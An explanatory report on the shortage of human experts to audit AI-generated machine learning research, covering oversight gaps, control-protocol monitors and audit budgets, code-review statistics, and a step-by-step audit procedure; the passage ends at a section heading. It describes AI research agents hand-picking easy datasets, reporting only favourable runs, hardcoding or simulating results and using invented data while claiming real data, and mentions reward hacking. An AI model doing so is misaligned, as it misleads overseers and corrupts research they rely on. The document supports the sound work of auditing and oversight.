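# The shortage of human experts to audit machine learning research done by AI

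## What a human audit of AI-generated research is

In a human audit of AI-generated research, a qualified person checks whether a project's code, experiments and conclusion are sound. The research is in machine learning, which develops and tests programs that learn from data. Much or all of the work has been done by an AI research agent, a system that carries out research tasks over many steps, including writing code, running experiments and reporting results. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each say AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Few people can check such work, and the hours they have available limit how much of it can be audited.

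Several kinds of checking fall short of an audit in this sense. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, instructs its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, establishes that an organisation has certain management processes, not that a given experiment is right. Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, an oral examination that tests whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it without AI help. The team's result could be right or wrong whether or not the team passes.

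An audit also needs a unit of work to examine. Bodkin and colleagues use the "contribution", a piece of work that changes the organisation's products or beliefs and for which a person or team answers. It may comprise hundreds of code changes or agent runs, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it. A research project is a similar unit. It covers one question, with its code, experiments and conclusion, whoever or whatever did the work. The size of the unit matters because every code change can be correct while the experiment as a whole compares the wrong things.

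### From question to adoption

In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, divides research at a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks across six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. The example laboratory, an invented case, shows where a person can step in. Its AI research agents finish 150 projects a week. One project begins when a researcher asks whether removing near-duplicate documents from a small language model's training data makes the model better at arithmetic.

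People still choose the research question. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its staff choose what to work on, decide which ideas and findings to pursue, and make the final decision on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. Once the question is chosen, the agent drafts a plan. Before the plan uses any computer time, a person can read it and ask which result would count against the idea.

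A good research plan doesn't guarantee that the research will be done well. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked the original authors to grade the results. The agents proposed directions close to the authors' own, but then rejected those hypotheses based on small datasets that were hand-picked or synthetic. Both also gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours. A reviewer who read only the plans might well have approved them, but one who checked again at the end of the first day would have had more problems to catch.

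Next the agent writes the code that filters the documents and submits it as a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code that shows which lines would be added and removed. In code review, another person reads the proposal, asks for corrections, and either merges it or turns it down. Waiting for review can slow the work down. *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) reports that AI is speeding up the production of code and that review is the next bottleneck. Code review checks whether a change works and leaves the rest of the software intact, but not whether the experiment answers the research question.

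Three terms are needed to follow the experiment itself.

- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that scores from different systems are comparable. In the invented project it is a list of arithmetic questions. A real one is CORE-Bench, in which, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes it, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun everything and confirm the results.
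- A baseline is the result that a new method has to beat. Here it is the score of the same model trained on the unfiltered data. Human performance can serve too: RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems that Kirgis and colleagues list, compares agents with human experts under time limits.
- A random seed is the number from which a computer generates the chance choices in a run, such as the model's starting values and the order of the data. The same seed reproduces those choices. A different seed gives a slightly different model and usually a slightly different score.

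Suppose the model trained on filtered data answers 64% of the questions correctly and the baseline answers 62%. If the baseline's scores range from 60% to 65% across five training runs with different seeds, the two-point gain may be luck. A report that gives only one score for each model doesn't show this variation, so a reader has to ask about seeds to find out.

After the agent analyses the scores and writes its report, somebody decides whether to apply the filter to the data for the laboratory's next large model. An audit is most useful just before that decision. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw that reaches a trained model is expensive to fix, because the model must be retrained, and may never be found.

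There is some data on how often people intervene while AI agents work. At OpenAI, over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. At Anthropic, the average number of interventions per coding session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Neither count measures how closely people examined the work. Bodkin and colleagues say the OpenAI figure does not separate a person who understood the code from one who merely reacted to a failed output.

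The kind of work people do also changes as agents take over more of a task. Epoch AI rates automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 2, a person mostly drives the work and reviews everything. At level 4, the AI system completes most of the task from a high-level request, and the person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues object that none of this requires understanding the work, and at level 4 an audit may be the first time anyone reads it closely.

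### Judging an action and auditing a claim

"Human review" can mean two quite different jobs. One is deciding whether to allow a flagged action, a single step by an AI agent that an automatic monitor has marked for a person to look at. For example, the agent in the arithmetic project might ask to delete a directory that other projects use. The reviewer may need only a few minutes to decide.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a working version of this kind of audit. A monitor follows an agent's session and can pause it and alert the user, who examines what happened and lets the work continue if the alert was a false alarm. The monitor reads the whole session because each step can look acceptable on its own even when the steps together produce a result nobody would have approved. The user therefore sometimes has to read through hours of agent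 activity to make what would otherwise be a quick decision.

An organisation can also decide in advance which AI actions need a person's approval. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies keep permission lists, which record what AI systems may do at each level of human approval, including what they may do without approval.

The other job is the audit itself, which means checking whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. This takes hours or days. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because in-depth grading required days of work from experts on the exact question.

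Their results also show why monitoring an agent for dangerous steps cannot replace checking its research. The agents completed all of the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They cited unprincipled choices of data and experiments, and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. Hand-picking a dataset is not a forbidden action, so a monitor that watches for dangerous steps has no reason to flag it. An agent can also take a step that deserves a flag during a project whose conclusion is correct.

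### Why control protocols depend on people

Flagged actions matter most in a control protocol, a set of safeguards meant to limit harm from an AI system even if nobody can trust it. A monitor reads what the agent does and scores each step or run by how suspicious it looks. The organisation sets a threshold, and a person judges whether anything scoring above it was harmful. The organisation can afford to have the monitor, but not a person, read everything. This arrangement relies on the person being right more often than the monitor. If nobody judges the flags, the organisation must either let the flagged steps through or stop the agent at every one, in which case false alarms halt ordinary research.

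So the number of people available limits how much the monitor can usefully flag. An audit budget is the number of audits, or hours of auditing, that an organisation can carry out in a given period. Studies of control protocols often express it as a share of the agent's runs. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports that in 2024 work by Greenblatt and colleagues, people could review only 2% of runs.

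In a hypothetical case, an agent makes 10,000 runs, of which ten are harmful, and people can review 200. At a certain threshold, the monitor flags eight of the ten harmful runs and 5% of the harmless ones, which is about 500. That makes about 508 flagged runs, so the organisation can either leave about 300 unread or raise the threshold and risk missing some of the eight. Even if all eight are among the 200 reviewed, the reviewers will see 24 false alarms for every harmful run. Because nearly all runs are harmless, an organisation that can review only 2% of runs needs a false-alarm rate of roughly 2% or less to review every flagged run.

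Some monitors cannot stay under the ceiling at any threshold. If a monitor gives its highest possible score to 3% of harmless runs, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 3%, so the monitor is useless when the ceiling is 2%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* also warns that test sets contain a far larger proportion of harmful runs than real use does, so the share of flags that are correct in a test is a poor guide to the share that will be correct in real use.

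Flagged actions and audits may also take up the same people's time. The example laboratory has 120 auditor-hours a week and allows eight hours per audit, so it can audit 15 projects, or one in ten. If its auditors must also judge 180 flagged actions at ten minutes each, that takes 30 hours and leaves 90, enough for 11 audits.

### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues provide terms for describing the shortage as a whole. They define oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the process and exercise informed control over it. A manager who approves work without reading it has some control but lacks understanding, while an expert who sees an error but cannot stop the project understands the problem but lacks control. Four terms follow from this definition.

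| Term | Meaning | In the example laboratory, for one week |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight demand | How much oversight the research needs | Management judges that each of the 150 projects needs an audit: 1,200 hours |
| Oversight capacity | The ability to oversee: expertise, staff time and tools | 120 auditor-hours, enough for 15 audits if the auditors know the subjects |
| Oversight achieved | The oversight that takes place | A deadline draws auditors away and they finish 12 audits: 96 hours |
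| Oversight gap | Demand minus the oversight achieved | 138 projects without an audit: 1,104 hours |

The last row subtracts the audits that were done, which may be fewer than the auditors had the capacity to do. Chan and colleagues stress this distinction because cost or negligence can lead an organisation to forgo oversight it could carry out. The first row depends on a judgement about how much auditing is needed. People weigh safety against cost and speed differently, so Chan and colleagues discuss changes in demand rather than its absolute level. If the laboratory decided that only the 40 projects bearing on its next model needed an audit, its gap would shrink from 138 audits to 28 with no additional auditing, assuming all 12 completed audits were of those projects.

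Automation could widen or narrow the gap, and Chan and colleagues give reasons for both. More capable AI systems might make fewer errors than people do, which would lower the demand for oversight. They might also make more, because their abilities are limited, because somebody has tampered with their training data, or because of reward hacking, in which a system earns a good score without doing the intended task. Automating routine coding frees researchers to spend time on oversight, but it also gives companies a motive to employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may spend the freed hours making models more capable, which raises the demand for oversight. Agents leave extensive logs, which make their work easier to inspect than a person's in some respects. But their results may rest on unfamiliar mathematics, and researchers who no longer work on the code themselves may lose the detailed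 knowledge they need to notice mistakes.

Using AI agents to do AI research could make oversight easier in some ways and harder in others. It could speed up the development of automatic oversight tools, and agents can be monitored continuously, which human staff would not accept. But agents also produce more experiments, code and decisions per week, each of which may need review. Faster progress raises the stakes of single decisions and puts the people who make them under time pressure. And if far fewer people take part in the research, a handful of them could end up making the decisions about dangerous capabilities, with few checks from inside or outside the company.

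Chan and colleagues present all this as possibilities, and they note that no one knows much about how often AI-introduced errors get past human review. They propose that companies sample AI-generated outputs and record the defects that turn up later, sorted by how much review each output had. This is easier for code than for research findings, because reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect in a paper, and some defects surface long after publication.

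Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI-generated work to widen the gap first, well before AI systems produce work that experts cannot follow. The little direct evidence fits that view. The reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues found the agents' papers badly written, yet rated their confidence in their own verdicts at 4 and 5 out of 5. But they had already spent months on the same questions, and few auditors will be so well prepared.

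## Estimating how much work needs checking

To estimate its auditing workload, a laboratory needs to know how many projects it finishes, how many hours its auditors have, and how long an audit takes. The example laboratory finishes 150 projects a week and has 120 auditor-hours a week. At 8 hours an audit, its auditors can check 15 projects, which leaves 135 unaudited even if they spend all their hours on audits.

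Postponing those 135 projects doesn't help much, because auditing them would take the auditors nine weeks, during which 1,350 new projects would arrive. If each auditor can spare 20 hours a week, auditing everything would take 60 auditors instead of 6.

The shortage gets worse when output grows faster than staff. The table shows what happens if the laboratory's output doubles while its auditing staff grows by 10%, and then both grow by the same proportions again.

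| | Projects a week | Auditor-hours | Completed audits | Unaudited projects | Share audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 150 | 120 | 15 | 135 | 10% |
| Output doubles, staff grows by a tenth | 300 | 132 | 16 | 284 | 5.3% |
| The same again | 600 | 145 | 18 | 582 | 3% |

After the first doubling, the laboratory has 150 more projects a week and completes one more audit. To keep auditing one project in ten, it would need 240 auditor-hours a week or have to cut each audit to 4.4 hours. Outsiders would find the shorter audits hard to spot, because the weekly report would still show 10% of projects audited.

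Eight hours is an assumption, and it may be too low. For a trial of their comprehension audits, Bodkin and colleagues allow about 1,000 auditor-hours for 22 audits, or roughly 45 hours each. That includes monitoring the organisation, preparing for the meetings and holding them. These audits test a team's understanding rather than its results, but the auditors still have to read the code, the experimental design and the findings first. At 45 hours an audit, the example laboratory could do fewer than three a week. A laboratory should time its first few audits before it plans around any figure.

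### Projects, lines, experiments and claims

A project can be anything from a small test to a month of agent work, so the number of projects alone is a poor measure of how much needs checking. Suppose the average project in the example laboratory contains 4,000 lines of new code, 20 training runs and five claims, such as that removing near-duplicate documents improves a model's arithmetic. A week's output is then 600,000 lines, 3,000 runs and 750 claims. To check all of it in 120 hours, auditors would have to cover 5,000 lines, 25 runs and about six claims every hour.

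Lines of code are the easiest to count, because version control software records every change. They are also the easiest to inflate, since AI systems can write more code than they need to and some files are generated automatically. Runs are worth counting because an agent might make 20 and report the best three, and an auditor who knows the total can ask about the other 17. Claims are closest to what the laboratory will act on, but somebody has to read the reports to count them.

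Simple totals can also overstate the work. If 40 of the 150 projects use the same scoring program, one careful audit of that program does part of the checking for all 40. A fault in the program could also spoil all 40 results. It makes sense to list shared code once, separately from the projects that use it.

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed measurements of output outgrowing review come from ordinary software development. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests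 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

Not all of this increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output, controlled for whatever affected everyone in the same month, and estimated that AI tools multiplied output by about 1.5. But reviewers have to deal with every pull request, not just the extra ones due to AI. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so the number per reviewer doubled. The amount each reviewer had to read grew even more, because the median pull request went from 35 lines to 61.

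The company's review process changed as follows.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Automated review overtook human review within months of the announcement. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled, so their number grew roughly ninefold. The number that received a written human comment rose by about two thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did.

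The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Silent approvals and automation accounted for the rest of the reviewing. Reviewers who approve silently may have read the code carefully and found nothing to mention. But a doubled load gives them good reason to skim, and He and colleagues cite developers who call AI output "an endless stream of AI slop".

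Overall turnaround times made it look as if reviewers had caught up when they hadn't. At the worst point in 2025, nine in ten merged pull requests were finished within about 66 hours of the first saved change, and this figure then fell. For pull requests that received a human review with comments, the equivalent figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall figure fell because a growing number of changes skipped this kind of review.

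### What the flat revert rate can show

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of the total. They should have risen if thinner review had let many more faults through. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. Developers were busier in general after these merges, but there was no significant sign over the next one or two weeks that they were disproportionately busy fixing bugs.

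This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The lost human reviews may not have been catching much, or the automated reviewers may have caught the same faults. But there may also be faults that nobody has found yet, because someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, and people at this company were examining a smaller share of the code.

Developers can also fix a fault without undoing the original change. He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied bug-fix pull requests per developer by 2.6, and pull requests overall by 1.8. They couldn't tell whether the additional fixes were for old faults or for faults in new AI-written code. Their check on later repairs counted only fixes by the same author in the same repository (a project's store of code) within two weeks. The company also decided which changes to label as AI-written, and may have used AI for safer changes. Neither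 measure covers service failures or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

Reverts would be an even weaker signal for research than for software. Broken software often crashes or annoys a customer. If the example laboratory wrongly concludes that removing near-duplicates helps, it will still have a working model, only slightly worse than it could have been. A low number of withdrawn findings would therefore be weak evidence that the research was sound, unless someone had re-examined a sample of old findings.

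The company is also unusual because it set no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new repositories, where the gains were largest. He and colleagues regard its productivity gains as an upper bound, not an industry average.

### Open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in code closer to AI research. They examined 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose by 183%. Among those who left traces of using AI tools, it rose by 202%. Contributors without traces also submitted over twice as much code as before, which suggests that looking for traces missed a lot of AI use.

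In early 2024, human reviewers left about four comments per thousand lines of code they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for pull requests with detectable AI use and to 46% for the others.

The rate may have fallen mainly because there was more code to review, rather than because reviewers lost interest. If contributors submit 2.8 times as much code and reviewers write the same number of comments, the rate falls to about 35%. The two measurements cover different groups of people, so the match could be partly a coincidence. But the same explanation fits the software company, where reviewers kept commenting on about three pull requests a month as the amount of code grew.

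The share of pull requests that received any human review fell much less. It stayed at about 80% for pull requests without detected AI use and was typically about 8 percentage points lower where AI use was detected. The gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted repositories by number of contributors instead of number of pull requests, so a few busy repositories may account for it.

Coverage was weakest for accounts that submit changes in bulk. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and less than 30% by 2026. The 2026 figure was about 40% among repositories that were active throughout, so part of the fall came from changes in the mix of repositories sampled. Bulk accounts' share of merged pull requests grew from 4.7% to 15.2%. Bodkin and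 colleagues defined these accounts by volume alone and did not establish how much AI they used.

The data are also limited in other ways as a measure of attention. The 17% of pull requests with traces of AI use by the end is a minimum, because many tools leave no trace. The line counts include automatically generated files, which reviewers wouldn't be expected to discuss. The comment counts exclude automated reviewers, which may have dealt with points that people used to raise. Commercial laboratories also work differently from open-source projects, so these percentages can't be applied directly to them.

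### What the laboratories report

The companies' figures on AI-written code measure different things. Anthropic reports that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into production in May 2026, counting the lines it can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Google's figure of 75%, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, is for new code that AI generated and engineers approved. OpenAI's 80% comes from an interview with its co-founder Greg Brockman. Production code may be the wrong thing to count for research audits, because much of the code behind an experiment never reaches production.

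These percentages also don't measure the volume of work, which auditors need to know. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

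METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI.

Someone planning reviews for this company could multiply the old workload by two, four or eight, depending on the kind of review. Growth in lines of code is the best guide for code review, while research audits need a count of projects or experiments, which none of these figures provides. Using the pace of progress would probably underestimate both workloads, because failed experiments and mistaken conclusions need checking too.

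Anthropic has also begun to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", and puts the share at 26%, up from effectively nothing at the start of the year, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. "Leads" means level 4 on the Epoch AI scale described earlier. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that more than 90% of the work is at level 3 (the AI does large parts of a task under close direction) or above. Anthropic derived the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

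Mint reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A second system reads transcripts of the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automatic review. About 50 of those transcripts reach a person each week.

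Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts per thousand. Together the two accounts imply that the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and that the system sends about one in every one to two million to people. The 2024 control research mentioned earlier assumed that people could review 2% of runs, or one in 50. The comparison is rough because transcripts and runs may differ in length, and because Anthropic's staff also see agents' work while doing their jobs. The published figures also don't show whether only 50 transcripts a week deserve a person's attention or whether people can handle only 50.

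### Papers and what they cost

Conference submissions give a count for the whole field. NeurIPS received 9,467 in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. Published totals for ICML 2026 conflict, but the organisers' fact sheet lists 24,661 submissions to the main track and 6,552 accepted papers (ICML, 2026).

ICML received about twice as many submissions in 2026 as in 2025. The conference's 2025 email to authors, quoted in the forum thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*, reported 12,107 submissions, 28% more than the year before. The thread also lists 1,037 for 2015 and 9,473 for 2024, an average growth of about 28% a year. Annual growth in that period ranged from about 2% in 2022 to about 48% in 2018, well below the doubling in 2026. The 2025 figure leaves out papers rejected without review and the 2026 figure may include them, which could account for some of the jump.

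AI writing tools are the obvious possible cause of the growth in submissions, though none of these totals shows how many papers AI wrote. Su and Su, who oversee research integrity for ICML, write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the number of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than the number of submissions. A laboratory looking for auditors will probably want many of the same reviewers.

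An AI system can now write a complete paper in about 15 hours for about $140, and many systems can run at the same time. Producing 150 papers would therefore cost about $21,000. If an auditor charges $100 an hour, an eight-hour audit costs $800, nearly six times as much as producing the paper.

An audit adds proportionally less to the cost of a larger project. In an experiment that Anthropic describes, AI agents worked for a combined 800 hours on an open problem in AI safety and used about $18,000 of computing. An $800 audit would add less than 5% to that cost. Laboratories can therefore easily afford to audit their expensive projects if they can find auditors, but auditing every cheap project would cost far more than doing the research.

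Chan and colleagues propose measuring the capital share of AI research spending, which is roughly the part spent on computing and equipment instead of staff. A rising share could give early warning of a growing workload. The software company's spending shifted sharply towards capital. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly bill for one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. A laboratory whose computing budget is growing this much faster than its payroll should expect its auditors to fall behind, and can work out by how much before the projects arrive.

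## Auditing one research project step by step

An auditor with eight hours can't check everything in a project. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) divides 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 requirements, about 416 per paper, that a reproduction attempt either meets or fails. An expert who knows the paper can check each requirement in under 15 minutes, but grading a single attempt still took experts tens of hours. At 15 minutes per requirement, the auditor could check 32 in eight hours.

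The auditor therefore has to pick one claim that somebody is about to act on, such as "removing near-duplicates improves arithmetic", and trace it back through the report, the code and the data. The audit report should list the claims that nobody checked. The times below are assumptions that add up to the example laboratory's eight hours, and a project with more at stake may need several times as long.

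| Step | What to open | Time | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the handover | The project's files | 30 minutes | Junior engineer |
| 1. Does the experiment answer the question? | The question, the plan, the list of datasets and measures | 1 hour | Experienced researcher |
| 2. Has test data leaked into training? | Data-loading code, training and test files | 1 hour | Junior engineer |
| 3. Does the code do what the report says? | The code and stored results behind the main number | 2 hours | Junior engineer |
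| 4. Did the baselines get as much tuning? | Settings and run records for both methods | 1 hour | Experienced researcher |
| 5. How many runs took place, and how many are in the report? | The computing platform's job records | 45 minutes | Junior engineer |
| 6. Does the main result survive a rerun? | The rerun command, on a clean machine | 30 minutes, plus machine time | Junior engineer |
| 7. Does the conclusion follow? | The conclusion, beside the findings so far | 45 minutes | Experienced researcher |
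| Write the verdict | Notes from every step | 30 minutes | Experienced researcher |

### What the project must hand over

Before the audit starts, the project should supply:

- all of its code, including the scripts that prepared the data and drew the figures
- the full, unedited logs of what the agent did
- a record of every run, including failed and abandoned ones, with its settings, seed and score
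- the exact version of each dataset, and how the agent divided it for training and testing
- one command that reproduces the main result.

The record of runs should come from the computing platform, because an agent that both runs the experiments and reports on them can leave some out. Collecting the records for an audit needn't take much human effort. *FARS* (2026) describes an automated system that wrote 166 machine learning papers in 417 hours, for about $1,120 each. The system saved its plans, code, logs and results to a public archive as it worked, and labelled each computing job with the part of the plan it belonged to.

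Auditors need the logs because many faults leave no trace in the final report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had an AI model audit projects by two AI research systems. The model saw either each project's paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. They tested four kinds of fault, using 200 cases for each, half of which had the fault.

| Fault | Catch rate, paper alone | Catch rate, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
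|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Test data in training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

With only the paper, the AI auditor did barely better than chance. It did much better when it also had the logs and code, but it still raised a false alarm on three in ten projects without the fault. These percentages may not hold for human auditors, since Luo and colleagues used a single AI model from 2025 and planted some of the faults by editing the code and logs. But a human who reads only the paper has the same basic problem, because a paper that describes one experiment looks the same whether the agent ran one or 20.

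Missing information is especially hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewing systems. Between them, the systems caught 93. Litvak had created all seven of the missed errors by deleting information from the paper rather than inserting a mistake.

If part of the package is missing, the auditor should send the project back. This takes half an hour, and it gives the team a reason to keep proper records next time.

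### Does the experiment answer the question?

Before looking at the results, the auditor reads the question and the plan and writes down which result would count against the claim and what other causes could produce a result that seems to support it. In the near-duplicates project, the filter removes documents, so the filtered model may have trained on less text or on text with a larger share of mathematics. Unless the agent controlled for both, a better arithmetic score doesn't show that removing duplicates helped.

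Both of the agent-written papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied had faults of this kind. In one project, the agent studied whether researchers can measure and control a language model's "personas" (its stable patterns of behaviour). The expert who graded it thought the agent had hand-picked the traits it tested and that one of its measures was potentially circular. The other project was to design a detector that warns when the data a model receives differ from its training data. The agent tested its ideas almost entirely on differences it had created artificially, so its results were little evidence of how well those ideas would work on differences that occur in practice.

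The choice of datasets is worth checking. Luo and colleagues offered the same two research systems 20 datasets with random names and asked them to pick four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of its selections, regardless of the list's order. The AI Scientist v2 chose about evenly from five levels of difficulty when it had no access to earlier results. When it had access to the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level.

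Someone who saw only the four chosen datasets wouldn't notice either habit. The auditor should ask which datasets were available and what reason the agent recorded, before it had any results, for its choice. Choosing the first four isn't well justified, but it's less worrying than choosing the easy ones.

### Has test data leaked into training?

Test data are examples that researchers hold back to score a finished model. A model that was trained on them can score well from memory. The auditor reads the code that loads and divides the data, then searches the training files for exact or slightly altered copies of the test questions. The near-duplicates project needs particular care because its training text may contain copies of the arithmetic questions, and a filter that removes copies would then change how often the answers appear in each model's training data.

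Test data can also leak in when an agent uses test scores to choose settings. Researchers normally reserve a separate portion of the data, called validation data, for such choices. The auditor can check for this leak by looking at which file each tuning script reads.

An implausibly good score is another warning sign. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, which limited any legitimate method to a score of about 80% or 70%. In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. This happened because the system had used only part of the data provided or had generated its own, not because of leakage. Its papers didn't always mention the change in data. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for research integrity in AI systems, includes a similar task with a ceiling of 70%, and counts an unexplained score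 well above that as fabrication.

Real projects seldom have a known ceiling on scores. A junior engineer can search for copied questions but may need to ask someone more experienced whether a score is plausible.

### Does the code do what the report says?

The auditor traces the main number in the report back to the stored result, then to the line of code that calculated it, then to the data that line used. Two hours isn't enough to read all 4,000 lines of an average project closely, but it should be enough to trace the main number and perhaps two or three others.

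Reviewers of ordinary papers may not look at the code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. One scientist said that an AI reviewer had reported an error that, if real, would invalidate the paper's core data, and that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code".

Chen, Zhao and colleagues automated this kind of check in *FABSCORE* and applied it to 144 AI-written papers. An AI coding agent listed the papers' numerical results and figures, 6,978 claims in all. It compared each claim with the code and stored results, and ran the code when reading wasn't enough.

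| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 50.0% | The code or a rerun supports the number |
| Unverifiable | 28.8% | The code is missing, or too incomplete to settle the matter |
| The experiment differs from the report | 16.8% | A script set a "success rate" of 0.85 and added random noise, without measuring anything |
| The result differs from the report | 3.0% | A paper claimed a difference of about 10 points where the stored result was 2.2 |
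| The data differ from the report | 1.4% | A paper claimed results on real data, but the code used invented data |

Chen and colleagues use "fabrication" for the last three verdicts, which together make up 21.2% of claims. The term covers any mismatch between the paper and the work behind it, even if nothing in the agent's logs suggests deceit. Incorrect formulas or measures accounted for 24% of the experiment mismatches, and these could easily be honest errors. Simulated values or numbers typed directly into the code accounted for 45%. These are harder to excuse, though Chen and colleagues suggest that the agents took such shortcuts when an idea was too complex for them to implement.

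Human experts examined 144 of the reported mismatches and confirmed 142, so false alarms were rare. Nobody measured how many mismatches the checker missed. The AI reviewers at one conference had raised concerns about only 14% of the mismatches that the checker found in 38 papers there. When they noticed a problem, it was usually because the text contradicted itself.

The auditor should start with the easiest check, which is to compare the report's numbers with the project's own logs. This takes minutes and needs no computing. Of the 206 result mismatches, 86% contradicted a log or file already in the project, and only 10% were found through a rerun.

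The share of claims that were verified was 98% for 30 papers from the FARS system, but only 20% for papers accepted at Agents4Science, a conference for research with AI as the main author. Another 69% of the Agents4Science claims were unverifiable. FARS's better records probably explain part of the difference, but it is also a newer and more elaborate system.

However, accurate reporting didn't make the FARS papers good research. Volunteers with access to the code, logs and raw outputs wrote 282 reviews of 140 FARS papers. The average rating was 3.2 out of 10, and only 18% of the reviews gave a 6, the rating that marks a paper as acceptable. The organisers recruited the reviewers, who chose which papers to review, so this wasn't an independent conference review. Still, the ratings are low enough to show that an auditor must do more than check that the numbers match the code.

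### Did the baselines get as much tuning?

The auditor opens the settings and run records for both the new method and the baseline, and compares how many settings the agent tried for each, how long each model trained and how much data it used. If the agent tried 20 settings for its own method and one for the baseline, the difference in scores may come from the extra tuning.

Late in the persona project, after an AI reviewer had rejected an early draft, one of the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues tested a rival method with the same training budget. The paper's main claim did not hold up in that comparison. An auditor who opened the files before that test could have found the same weakness by asking how much training each method had received.

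Who wrote the baseline's code also matters. In the detector project, the agent's AI reviewer objected that the comparisons relied on the agent's own versions of earlier methods. Beating your own version of a method is weaker evidence than beating the code its inventors released, because your version may contain mistakes that lower its score.

The hardest fault to find is a missing baseline. For the near-duplicates filter, the obvious comparison is a model trained after removing the same number of documents at random. If random removal improves the model's arithmetic just as much, the improvement didn't come from targeting near-duplicates. Nothing in the project's files will point to the missing comparison, so the auditor has to think of it.

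### How many runs took place, and how many are in the report?

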